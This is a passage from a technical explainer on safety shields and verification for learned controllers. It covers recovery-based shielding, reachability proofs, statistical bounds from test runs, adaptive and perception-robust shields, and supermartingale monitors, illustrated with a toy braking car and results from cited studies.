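| New shield, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
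| New shield, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |

The last two rows differ only in the backup, and the learned backup cut the error by about half on both tasks. It made more states recoverable, especially where the policy needed them. Near the quadrotor's ceiling, the share of tested states that were recoverable rose from 36% to 69%. Model predictive shielding had an average error of 1.99 metres on the quadrotor, which is larger than the radius of the loop.

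Part of that gap comes from training. Model predictive shielding adds its shield to a policy that has already been trained. In a separate test on the quadrotor, Yun and colleagues did the same with their own shield. The quadrotor was safe in every run, but training with the shield reduced the errors by another 41% to 45%. The policy trained with the shield also depends on it. When the researchers switched the shield off, the quadrotor crossed the ceiling in every run.

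The 2.2% of unsafe runs under model predictive shielding are puzzling, because Bastani's proof rules them out if the predictions are exact and the run starts in a recoverable state. Yun and colleagues suspect that rapid switching between the two controllers near the edge of the lane caused them. The starting states may also have contributed. The new shield's backup could recover from all of them, but the backup used in model predictive shielding may not have been able to.

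For the vehicle, Yun and colleagues could measure how much a good backup still misses by comparing its recoverable states with a numerical calculation of the largest control invariant set. With a horizon of 3 seconds instead of 1, the recoverable states covered 98% of that set at a speed of 5 metres per second. This is the best evidence that a shield based on recovery needn't be conservative, although it comes from one speed in a system with only three variables. Calculating the largest set for the quadrotor would be impractical.

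### Fitting the simulation between two actions

The shield has to finish each check before the next action is due, or fall back on the backup. The reported times differ enormously:

| Test | Backup steps per check | Time per decision | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, vehicle | 20 | 0.34 ms | 50 ms |
| Yun and colleagues, quadrotor | 100 | 0.62 ms | 20 ms |
| Yun and colleagues, quadrotor with two added walls | 100 | 0.82 ms | 20 ms |
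| Knoedler and colleagues, real quadcopter | 50, for each of 64 disturbance sequences | up to 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Goodall, cart-pole | 5 | 749 ms | – |
| Goodall, cart-pole | 100 | 6,495 ms | – |

With a known model, the shield can finish its calculations in time. Yun and colleagues' computation time less than doubled when they went from three variables to ten and from 20 simulated steps to 100. They used a data-centre graphics processor, which a small drone can't carry, but the calculation for the quadrotor took less than a thirtieth of the available time. Knoedler and colleagues' method ran fast enough on a laptop. Goodall's method is much too slow for a physical cart-pole, because the pole would fall before the shield finished calculating.

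Training the backup for the quadrotor took 40 minutes, and training the policy took almost 13 hours. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the policy's training, since the shield keeps any policy safe.

### Judged by the backup

This kind of shield may stop a policy that was never in danger. Suppose the car's road has an exit shortly before the wall. A learned policy that takes the exit at speed 5 is safe, but a shield whose backup can only brake in a straight line will not let the car approach that fast. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, identify this as a key source of conservatism in the whole family of methods, because the shield checks whether the backup manoeuvre would work, not whether the learned policy would stay safe.

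They also show that model predictive shielding is a special case of a method called gatekeeper, which searches for a plan that follows the learned policy for some time and then switches to the backup. Gatekeeper can allow the manoeuvre if it finds a plan in which the car passes the exit before the backup has to take over. Model predictive shielding requires that the backup be able to take over after a single step.

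A longer horizon makes more states recoverable, but it can't make up for a backup that heads in the wrong direction. Engineers can measure the problem before deployment by sampling states that the policy is likely to visit and counting how many are recoverable, as Yun and colleagues did. The count doesn't have to be proved correct, because an error in it affects only how often the shield intervenes.

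The verified set V can be harder to choose than the examples suggest. A stopped car is safe in front of a wall, but an aeroplane can't stop in flight, so its V might consist of states from which it can circle at a safe height. Stopping is unsafe in the fast lane of a motorway, so the states in a car's V would have to include the positions and speeds of the vehicles behind it. Those variables add dimensions to V, and engineers still have to verify all of it before the first run.

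## Can the proof be limited in advance to the region the policy uses?

A recovery shield checks a path before every action. If the learned policy will not change after deployment, engineers can do all the checking beforehand and limit it to the states the policy can reach. They usually find these states with forward reachability analysis, which found the car's 14 reachable states by running both initial states through the closed loop.

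### Pushing boxes forward

A continuous system has infinitely many initial states, so the program handles them in groups. The simplest group is a box, which gives each variable a lower and an upper limit. For each box, the program finds limits on the policy's action and then computes a new box containing every state to which those actions could lead. For the car, which starts at rest at distance 9 or 10, the boxes are:

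| Step | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 to 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 to 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 to 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 to 2 | 0 |

The last step adds nothing new, so the boxes from steps 0 to 6 form an inductive invariant of this policy's closed loop. Seven steps of computation therefore prove safety for runs of any length, without anyone guessing a formula such as the one for J.

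If the program runs out of time before it reaches such a fixed point, it has only a finite-horizon certificate, which covers the steps computed so far. This can be of little use. For example, a car that brakes from (9, 5) hits the wall on the fourth step but would still get a certificate for the first three.

### How a safe policy fails the check

Suppose the car may also start at distance 8. The learned policy is safe from there too, but a simple box analysis can't prove it. At step 3 the box covers distances 3 to 5 at speed 2. The policy brakes at distance 3 and coasts at 4 and 5, so the program records an action between -1 and 0. The next box covers distances 1 to 4 and speeds 1 to 2, although the car can be in only three states, (2, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2).

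One of the extra states is (4, 1), where the policy would accelerate, so the program now has to allow every action from -1 to 1. The next box has speeds from 0 to 3 and distances from -2 to 4. The program therefore reports a possible crash, although no run of this policy comes close to one.

Splitting the box at distance 4, where the policy changes its action, removes the error, and the analysis again reaches a fixed point. But every split adds boxes to track, and any error that remains carries over into all later steps. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* describes how the excess in such sets grows with the time horizon.

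One response is to train the policy so that the bounds stay tight. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) took this approach in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, for systems whose dynamics are also modeled by a neural network. Verifying K steps ahead then means bounding one very deep network, and the bounds get looser as K grows. They trained in phases, adding one step to the verified horizon each time and retraining on regions that came close to failing. Where one controller couldn't be safe from every initial state, they trained separate controllers for different initial states. The verified horizon was up to ten times longer than with earlier methods, but the proofs still covered a fixed number of steps.

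### Tracing a failure back to its cause

When the analysis fails, engineers need to know which action to change, and it is often not the last one. Kresse and colleagues address this with ReachECO, a repair program for controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. Such a controller can be trained like a neural network and then converted exactly into a digital circuit. ReachECO splits boxes of states along the cell boundaries, so it always uses the exact action. Its remaining errors come from approximating the physics and from merging boxes to save time.

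Here is how the method would repair the car's policy if the car could start at (7, 3):

1. The forward analysis goes through (4, 3) to (1, 3), where the policy's next action causes a crash.
2. The program tries the other actions at (1, 3). They all cause a crash, so it marks that state as lost and goes back to (4, 3).
3. At (4, 3) it looks for an action that allows two safe steps. Braking leads to (2, 2), and braking again leads to (1, 1).
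4. It changes the action at (4, 3) to braking and repeats the forward analysis, which now ends safely at (1, 0).

Fixing two failures may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver then looks for a set of changes that resolves every failure while staying close to the original policy. If no such set exists, the program tries to intervene earlier.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the method is sound, meaning that any controller it returns is safe for the stated horizon, given correct bounds on the physics. The completeness guarantee is more limited. If some controller with the same cells and actions would pass the program's checks, an exhaustive search will find one that passes. The guarantee doesn't cover safe controllers that fail those checks because the boxes are too coarse. The experiments also searched only a few candidate actions, since trying them all would take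 too long. An answer of "unknown" therefore doesn't mean that no safe repair exists.

The three test systems received different kinds of certificate:

| Task | State variables | Certificate covers | Time | Cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (ACC) | 2 | unlimited time | 19 s | not comparable |
| Spacecraft docking (Docking2D) | 4 | every run until it docks | 15 to 65 min | 0 to 3,309 |
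| Driving past obstacles (Car2D) | 4 | up to 100 steps, or until the goal | 42 s | 39 |

In the cruise-control task, a car must not hit the one ahead. Before repair, the five trained controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of test runs. After repair, all five had a fixed point and therefore a proof for unlimited time, and their average reward had risen from 2,434 to 3,861. But the starting states covered about 96% of the relevant safe region, so one can learn little from this result about how much work is saved by checking only where the policy goes. Knowing the safe region in advance also made the program much faster. On a smaller version of the task, it took 3 seconds when it had the exact region and 163 seconds when it had only the unsafe states and didn't record lost ones.

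Docking is a better test of a restricted proof. The analysis ran for more than 850 steps before every box had reached the dock. One of the three controllers was safe from the certified starts and needed no repair, even though it broke the speed limit in 4.4% of test runs from a wider ring of starting positions. The car's original policy was also safe from its certified starts but unsafe from some others.

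The Car2D controller had passed 1,000 test runs without a collision, but the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. Some of the 39 repaired cells lie where the test runs almost never went. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether those cells contained rare real failures or only errors in the boxes. All three systems are small, and the researchers say the main challenge is higher dimensions.

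### Proving part of the policy and shielding the rest

Repair is unnecessary if a shield can cover the regions where the proof fails. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) divides the policy's inputs into regions where a verifier proves that the policy obeys a safety rule and regions where the policy might violate it, and runs the shield only in the latter.

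A sampling program first divides the input space and guesses which regions are safe. An exact network verifier then checks those guesses. One task left about 60,000 remaining regions, so a clustering step merges them to let the machine quickly look up which kind of region it is in. Merging may put some safe inputs under the shield, which takes extra time but does no harm.

On a task where an agent moves around a two-dimensional arena, verification took about two hours per policy. Running the shield at every step made episodes 31 to 40 times slower. With the new method, the shield ran in 29% to 45% of steps and the slowdown fell to between 13 and 22 times. For a simulated robot with a distance sensor, the slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times, but the researchers skipped the exact verification, so that robot's regions have only a statistical guarantee.

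Here the verifier proves a rule about single actions. In the arena, the agent must not move towards an obstacle by more than the measured distance to it. This rule suits an agent that can stop at once. For the car, the corresponding rule would be "in the next step, never drive further than the remaining distance", which permits braking at (2, 3), where a crash is already unavoidable.

The method can support long-run safety if the rule has been proved safe, as the car's control envelope has. The learned policy breaks the envelope in six of the 45 states from which braking avoids a crash, all at speed 3 or 4. A shield that runs only at speed 3 or more would therefore keep the car safe when it starts in any of the 45 states, and the shield would never run when the car starts in one of the original starting states.

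The advantage of this division over forward reachability is that every input belongs to a proved region or a shielded one, so an intervention can't take the system outside the cases the argument covers. The policy's behavior affects only how often the shield runs. But retraining the policy still requires repeating the verification.

### A small network at the end of a large one

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies this kind of shielding to robots controlled by large pretrained models, which are far too big to verify. In its system, FEARL, the large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 neurons. The small network also takes in the safety sensor readings and outputs the action. The verifier checks only the small network, but it does so for every list the large model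 could send, so the result holds even if the large model is badly mistaken.

Across four simulated set-ups, the certified share of the input space ranged from 79% to 99%. The shield changed at most 1.13% of actions, and no run broke a safety rule. Even a few changes can reduce task completion, which fell from 80% to 68% in the set-up with the 1.13% rate.

A physical robot then drove 18 shielded episodes and had no collisions, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without the shield. It reached its goal in 61% of episodes with or without the shield.

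FEARL's rules also ban individual actions. Indoors, for example, the robot must not drive forward if an obstacle is within 0.2 metres ahead. It moves at most about 0.06 metres per step, so the rule leaves a margin, but nobody proves that a permitted action always exists. If there are obstacles within 0.2 metres on both sides, the rules ban turning left, turning right and driving forward, which are the robot's only three actions.

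The certificate is also statistical. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume breaks a rule. But a robot may spend most of its time in a tiny part of the input space, and the violations may lie there, so the paper's bound multiplies the 0.5% by the highest density of visits. If a robot spent its time evenly over 1% of the space, that density would be 100, and with 79% of the space certified, the bound would allow violations in about 39% of decisions.

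### How much do safe test runs prove?

Test runs avoid this problem because they measure failures where the policy actually goes. Suppose engineers run a policy n times from independently drawn starts, and no run fails. If each run had a probability p of failing, the chance of this result would be

(1 - p)^n

With 95% confidence, the engineers can rule out every p that makes this chance smaller than 0.05. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 - p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 - p) is about -p, so

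p ≈ -ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 safe runs, the failure probability is therefore at most about 3 in 10,000. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day could still have three crashes a day. Showing that the probability is below one in a million takes about three million safe runs. A single failure among the 10,000 runs raises the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

This bound is attractive because it doesn't depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network. It also needs no model of the physics if the tests use the real machine. But it covers only runs of the tested length.

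Small tests can easily miss infrequent collisions. The five arena policies that Corsi and colleagues examined had no collisions in 100 trials, which only limits the collision rate to about 3%. A separate measurement without the shield found rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. The physical robot's 18 safe episodes are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%.

Engineers can test a learned certificate in the same way, by counting a run as a failure if any visited state breaks one of the certificate's conditions. If 10,000 new runs contain no violation, the probability that another run will contain one is at most about 3 in 10,000. The comparison by Rickard and colleagues showed that this test adds nothing to a direct count of crashes if the only question is whether runs are safe.

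### Keeping the test data separate

The runs must be new because a learner can fit a certificate to any finite set of runs. In the extreme case, it could propose the set of all states the training runs visited. If those runs were safe, they would all stay in the set, however dangerous the policy was elsewhere. The 3/n bound applies only if the candidate was fixed before the test runs began.

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, build this separation into a shield for systems with unknown dynamics. They look for a set in which, from every state, some choice of actions keeps the system inside for N steps with probability at least 1 - ε. They use one batch of data to grow a candidate set and a second batch, collected independently after fresh resets, only to certify it. If the candidate fails certification,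 the old shield stays in place.

The guarantee would not hold without the second batch. The statistical bound holds with high confidence for any one set chosen in advance. But a search through many sets tends to pick one that looks safe partly because of chance errors in the data, and checking that set against the same data can't reveal those errors.

Like any control invariant set, the certified set remains valid after retraining. The certificate is also stronger than an ordinary N-step certificate, because the system is still in the set at the end and can start another N steps. The risk accumulates, so with ε = 0.01 the guaranteed chance of lasting 100 such periods is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

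The method makes a strong assumption about the dynamics. The probabilities of the next states must be a linear combination of known features of the current state and action, and only the coefficients may be unknown. The method also needs a safe set to start from. Each certification can be wrong, so 20 updates at 99% confidence each could carry a total risk of up to 20%.

### When the visited states change

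A bound from test runs applies only to the starts that the engineers sampled and the closed loop that they tested. Ten thousand safe runs of the car from distances 9 and 10 give no information about a start at (7, 3). If new conditions make some of the sampled starts more common, by a factor of at most M, the bound becomes 3M/n. No such factor exists for a start that the sampling distribution excluded.

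Changing the controller has a similar effect. Let δ be the probability that, at some point in a run, the new controller acts differently from the old one. Runs without such a difference are the same as before, so the new failure probability is at most

3/n + δ

After 10,000 safe runs, a change that affects 1% of runs raises the bound from 0.03% to 1.03%. Retraining usually affects far more runs. If it changed each decision independently with probability 1%, over 99% of 500-step runs would contain a difference, and the bound would be useless.

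Adding a shield after testing also changes the controller, so engineers should test the policy with the shield switched on and repeat the tests after retraining.

With a proof, they can do better, because they can decide in advance which changes it should cover. For the car starting at rest from distance 9 or 10, the choices are:

| What the proof allows | States it must cover |
|---|---|
| The learned policy only | 14 |
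| The learned policy or braking, switching at any time | 25 |
| Any policy behind a shield | 30 |
| Any policy behind a shield, from any safe start | 45 |

A program can find the 30 states in two steps. It first explores forward from the two starts under every possible action, which gives 35 states in which the car has not crashed. It then uses the backward search from the shielding game to remove the five from which a crash is unavoidable. Braking in any of the remaining 30 states keeps the car within them, so they are an inductive invariant of the backup controller, and a shield can use them for any policy.

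Covering every future policy therefore takes about twice as many states as covering the current one, but a third fewer than the full invariant. Allowing a new starting state can also add few states to the proof. For example, allowing the car to start at (7, 3) adds only that state, because braking leads to (5, 2) and coasting leads to (4, 3), both of which the proof already covers.

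## What if the model, the sensors or the disturbances are not as assumed?

The 30-state proof covers every policy behind a shield, but only if the car behaves as modeled. Every braking step has to reduce the speed by one, the shield has to receive the true distance and speed, and nothing else may push the car. Full-state proofs and visited-state checks share these assumptions. The main advantage of checking at runtime is that the machine can compare the assumptions with what happens.

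### A brake that sometimes fails

Suppose a braking step occasionally has no effect, so the car coasts. At (3, 3), on the edge of I, braking should take the car through (1, 2) and (0, 1) to a stop at (0, 0). If the first braking step fails, the car moves to (0, 3) and hits the wall on the next step. A failure at speed v reduces the safety margin, d - v(v-1)/2, by v, so a single failure makes a moving car with no margin crash.

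If engineers know that at most k braking steps will fail during a stop, they can require

d ≥ v(v-1)/2 + kv

because a failure costs most at the start, when the car is fastest. If each braking step instead fails independently with probability 10%, no distance removes the risk completely, but extra distance reduces it quickly. For a car that brakes from speed 3:

| Distance | Failures it can always survive | Chance of a crash |
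|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 27.1% |
| 6 | 1 | 3.7% |
| 9 | 2 | 0.39% |
| 12 | 3 | 0.04% |

Checking at runtime doesn't help if the check uses the same wrong model. A recovery shield simulates braking from (3, 3), and because the simulated car stops just in time, the shield lets the policy go there. A permissive shield can increase the danger, because a policy trained behind it may learn to use all the margin the model predicts. The original learned policy kept at least 2 units of margin throughout its run from distance 10.

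A machine that records its own motion will detect that it reached (0, 3) when the model predicted (1, 2). If it is at the edge of I, it detects the error too late, but further from the wall it still has time to correct the model.

### Updating the proof from measurements

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, build shields that make such corrections. In one example, a train has to stop before position e. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, and nobody knows θ or φ exactly. The shield keeps a lower bound θ_low and an upper bound φ_high. Full braking, u = -B, then slows the train at a rate of at least

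b = θ_low·B - φ_high

and a train at position x with speed v can stop in time if b is positive and

x + v²/(2b) ≤ e

An expert proves once that this condition defines an invariant for any correct bounds, so when better measurements raise b, the invariant grows without a new proof. At 20 metres per second, for example, the train needs 80 metres to stop if the bounds guarantee a braking rate of only 2.5 metres per second squared, but about 45 metres if measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 4.4.

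Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a bound based on the average of n measurements needs an allowance of zσ/√n, where z depends on the accepted chance of error and is about 4.75 for one in a million. With σ = 0.5 metres per second squared, the allowance is 2.4 metres per second squared after one measurement and 0.24 after a hundred. The shield subtracts each accepted chance of error from a fixed safety budget and stops updating bounds when the budget runs out. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the initial budget.

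A learned policy can decide how to spend the budget and how many measurements to combine, but it must decide before it receives the measured values. Otherwise, it could pick the most favorable ones and make the brakes look better than they are. For a similar reason, the shield never uses the same measurement in two control steps.

Feng and colleagues compared adaptive shields with fixed ones that never update their bounds:

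| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on new tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on new tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | -5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

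Neither kind of shield allowed a crash, and the adaptive shields recovered much of the reward that the fixed shields lost. The robot never learned to cross the river with the fixed shield, but with the adaptive one it learned to approach the bank, switch on its lamp and follow the river until it saw the bridge. The proofs took some expert work, but 27 of the 32 conditions needed little or no human guidance.

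The theorem assumes that the real system follows the given equations for some fixed values of the unknown parameters θ. Learning at runtime can correct a wrong parameter value, but it can make a model with the wrong structure more dangerous. For example, no single θ describes a brake that fails at random. After a hundred successful braking steps, the shield could infer that the brakes are strong and let the train use up its margin just before the next failure.

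### Planning for the worst plausible model

If the outcomes are random, engineers can estimate their probabilities in advance. Suppose they test the car's brake 1,000 times and see 100 failures. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 8% to 12%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields that account for the whole interval by assuming the worst probability in it at every step, which for the brake is 12%. At (3, 3), this raises the calculated crash risk from 27% to 32%.

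Their shield also keeps track of how much risk the policy may still take. Suppose the car is at (6, 3) with a risk budget of 5% and, for simplicity, a known failure rate of 10%. Coasting leads to (3, 3), where the crash risk is at least 27.1%, so the shield forbids it. Braking leads to (4, 2) with probability 90% and to (3, 3) with probability 10%. The lowest possible risk at (4, 2) is 1.1%, so the average is

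0.9 × 1.1% + 0.1 × 27.1% ≈ 3.7%

and the shield allows braking. The car can carry the unused part of the budget forward. If the brake works, it may continue from (4, 2) with a budget of about 2.5%. This bookkeeping limits the total risk of a run, which the earlier Pac-Man shields did not.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows stays within the risk limit for every model whose probabilities lie in the intervals. Under further conditions, the shield also loses almost no reward compared with the best policy that is safe for all those models. The safety guarantee holds for the real system with the same confidence that the intervals contain the true probabilities.

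The engineers need samples of every action in every state of a finite model. They also must know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability any possible transition can have, because a transition missing from the samples might still occur. In three simulated environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action and state, the robust shields met the required safety level. Shields based on a single best estimate often missed it when samples were limited. But with very few samples, the robust shield sometimes couldn't be built, and otherwise it tended to reduce reward a lot. Each safety measurement used only 15 test runs, so the proof is much stronger evidence than the tests.

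The need for samples everywhere is a problem for visited-state methods. The shield relies on emergency braking close to the wall, but a policy that always brakes early provides no data about it. Engineers therefore have to test the backup controller in states that the policy normally avoids.

### The right check on the wrong state

Suppose the car's sensor overstates the distance by 1. The car is at (5, 3), but the shield reads (6, 3), where coasting is safe, so it lets the policy coast. The car then moves to (2, 3), where it can no longer avoid a crash. The shield's calculation for (6, 3) was correct, but it doesn't apply to (5, 3). A larger invariant or a longer simulation would not have helped.

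If the error is never more than 1, the shield can check every distance consistent with the reading, here 5, 6 and 7, and allow only actions that are safe at all of them, which leaves only braking. But a neural network that estimates position from camera images has no obvious limit on its error.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a single estimate into a set of plausible states. The method chooses a cut-off from the network's scores on calibration images, which must have known true states and must not have been used in training. The prediction set for a new image contains every state that passes the cut-off. This set contains the true state with probability at least 1 - α if the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images.

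The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. An action is acceptable in a state if the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps is at most λ, assuming the best possible play after that action.

A local guarantee would cover one decision, ensuring with probability at least 1 - α that the action is acceptable in the true state. It would still assume perfect perception from the next step on. Scarbro and colleagues present it as an aim because the calibration images would have to match those that the shielded machine encounters, and in practice the machine has to be calibrated before anyone knows which states it will reach under the shield.

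A global guarantee covers a whole run. They prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 - (1 - λ)^n

but only for a machine with perfect perception that starts in a safe state and always has an allowed action. Even then, the bound weakens quickly. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, it is 96%. To keep it below 5%, λ would have to be about 0.0017. Perception errors also accumulate: if each prediction set misses the true state with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in 30 images is 79%.

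The test case was a simulated robot that followed the centre line of an airport taxiway, with 15 possible states and three actions. Raising the coverage level, 1 - α, reduced the chance of leaving the taxiway but made the prediction sets larger. If a set includes one state where only a left turn is safe and another where only a right turn is safe, the shield can't allow any action and the robot gets stuck. With 95% coverage, this happened rarely enough that the robot completed more runs than with a shield that relied on the network's single estimate. With 99% or more, the robot often got stuck and completed fewer.

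Changing the policy changes how often the machine visits each state, so the calibration images may no longer match the images it encounters. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state, since these rates don't depend on how often the machine visits that state. The shield combines intervals for these rates with the history of actions and network outputs to calculate a range for the probability of each true state.

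In their example, the system is in state 1 or state 2, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then produces an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is at least

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and, by a similar calculation, at most 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the shield requires 60% confidence, it blocks the action.

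This shield has a proved safety bound for a finite number of steps, but it requires exact knowledge of the dynamics. Fog could also push the error rates outside their intervals. The version with the proof was too slow for the largest models tested, and a faster version based on sampling has no such guarantee.

### When something pushes the system elsewhere

The learned policy's bug at (4, 3) is harmless only if nothing disturbs the car. On its run from distance 10, the car passes through (7, 2) and coasts. If a push during that step adds 1 to its speed, it arrives at (4, 3) instead of (5, 2), coasts to (1, 3) and crashes. The proof for the 14 reachable states assumes no pushes, so it doesn't rule out this crash, and no number of safe runs without pushes would have revealed the danger.

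A shield based on I survives this push because it brakes at (4, 3), but the same push at (3, 3) would cancel the brake and cause a crash. The full-state proof covers many more states than the policy visits, but only the disturbances in its model.

A worst-case invariant, which allows for every disturbance within fixed limits, guarantees safety for unlimited time, even if an opponent chooses the disturbances. But it may contain only a tiny set of states. For example, if the brake can fail any number of times in a row, no moving car is safe, however far it is from the wall.

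A probabilistic invariant keeps more states. From (12, 3), braking fails to prevent a crash only 0.04% of the time, which may be acceptable. But that figure holds only if the failures are independent. If 1% of stops happen on ice and the brakes have no effect there, the crash risk is at least 1% from any distance. The guarantee may also cover only a limited number of steps, as in the shield by Hashimoto and colleagues. Past frequencies provide no bound on the risk if an opponent chooses when to interfere.

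Feng and colleagues combine the two approaches in their aircraft task. Their shield treats the other aircraft as an adversary until observations show that it follows the collision-avoidance rules, and then permits a gentler manoeuvre. This is why the adaptive shield scored 6.6 and the fixed one only 4.5. But the model assumes that an aircraft following the rules will continue to do so.

### Betting against a certificate

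Two monitors from October 2026 test whether a certificate for a random system still holds after deployment. They use observations from a single run and don't need a model of how the system has changed. They evaluate steps that have already happened, whereas the lookahead monitor by Henzinger and colleagues examines states the system could enter next.

The certificates are based on supermartingales. A supermartingale is a sequence of random values M_0, M_1, M_2, ... whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never higher than the current value:

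E[M_{t+1} | history up to t] ≤ M_t

One example is a gambler's money in a casino where every game is fair or unfavourable. If the values start at c and are never negative, the probability that they ever reach a level L is at most c/L (Ville's inequality).

Cao and colleagues monitor barrier functions B that are never negative, are at least 1 in every unsafe state, and don't increase on average while the system is safe. By Ville's inequality, a system that starts in state x0 becomes unsafe with probability at most B(x0). If B starts at 0.02, at least 98% of runs stay safe forever. A change in the system may make B increase on average, and then this bound may no longer hold.

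The monitors detect such a change by placing simulated bets against the certificate. Giacobbe and colleagues demonstrate this with their hill-climbing robot, whose certificate allows it to slip on one step in four. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step it sets a stake s between 0 and 1, and after the step it multiplies its wealth by 1 + sW, where the score W is 3/4 for a slip and -1/4 for a forward step.

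With a stake of 0.4, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a forward step by 0.9. If the robot slips, slips again, moves forward and slips, the wealth goes

1, 1.3, 1.69, 1.52, 1.98

If the certificate holds, the robot slips with probability 1/4 and the expected factor is

0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1

so the wealth is itself a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, it ever reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, however long it runs. It can adapt its stakes to past scores as long as it sets each one before seeing the result.

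No similar bound guarantees that the monitor will detect a violation before an accident. Even with the maximum stake, the wealth can't reach 20 before the sixth slip. With a stake of 0.4, the monitor typically needs around 40 steps if the robot slips half the time, and around 600 if it slips 30% of the time. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a bound on the detection time, but only for violations that last long enough. For a robot that slips half the time, their bound guarantees a 95% chance of detection within about 770 steps, with a suitable stake, but the robot could have an accident long before then.

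They tested three ways of choosing the stake. The monitor could weigh all past scores equally, favour recent scores, or favour scores from nearby states. These are the numbers of detections in 50 runs, with the median delay in observations where at least half of the runs raised an alarm:

| System and change | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
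| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building, the certificate failed in some states but held on average over the run, so only the monitor that compared nearby states could detect the failure. The 5% weaker controller violated its certificate at every step, yet each monitor missed the violation in more than half of the runs. On 48 settings with neural controllers and certificates, the monitor that favoured nearby states raised alarms in 43% of runs, compared with about 11% for the other two.

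The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately. A fleet that makes 1,000 runs with valid certificates could have about 50 false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm across all 1,000 runs at 5%, the threshold would have to rise from 20 to 20,000. For the robot that slips half the time, detection would take around 130 steps instead of 40.

Cao and colleagues also let the threshold change during a run. A "patient" monitor starts with a high threshold that falls over time, and an "impatient" one starts with a low threshold that rises. With valid certificates and a constant threshold set for a 5% limit, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. On the robot arm with injected faults, the threshold made a large difference to safety:

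| Response | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| No stopping | 46% |
| Stop at alarm, patient threshold | 36% |
| Stop at alarm, constant threshold | 22% |
| Stop at alarm, impatient threshold | 11% |

The impatient threshold increased the theoretical limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%, although the monitor raised no alarms in the fault-free runs. Most of the remaining unsafe runs became unsafe too quickly for the monitor to respond. In some, the arm left its permitted area within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence.

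A run can become unsafe even when the certificate holds. If B starts at 0.02, a valid certificate still allows up to 2% of runs to become unsafe, with no violation to trigger the monitor's alarm.
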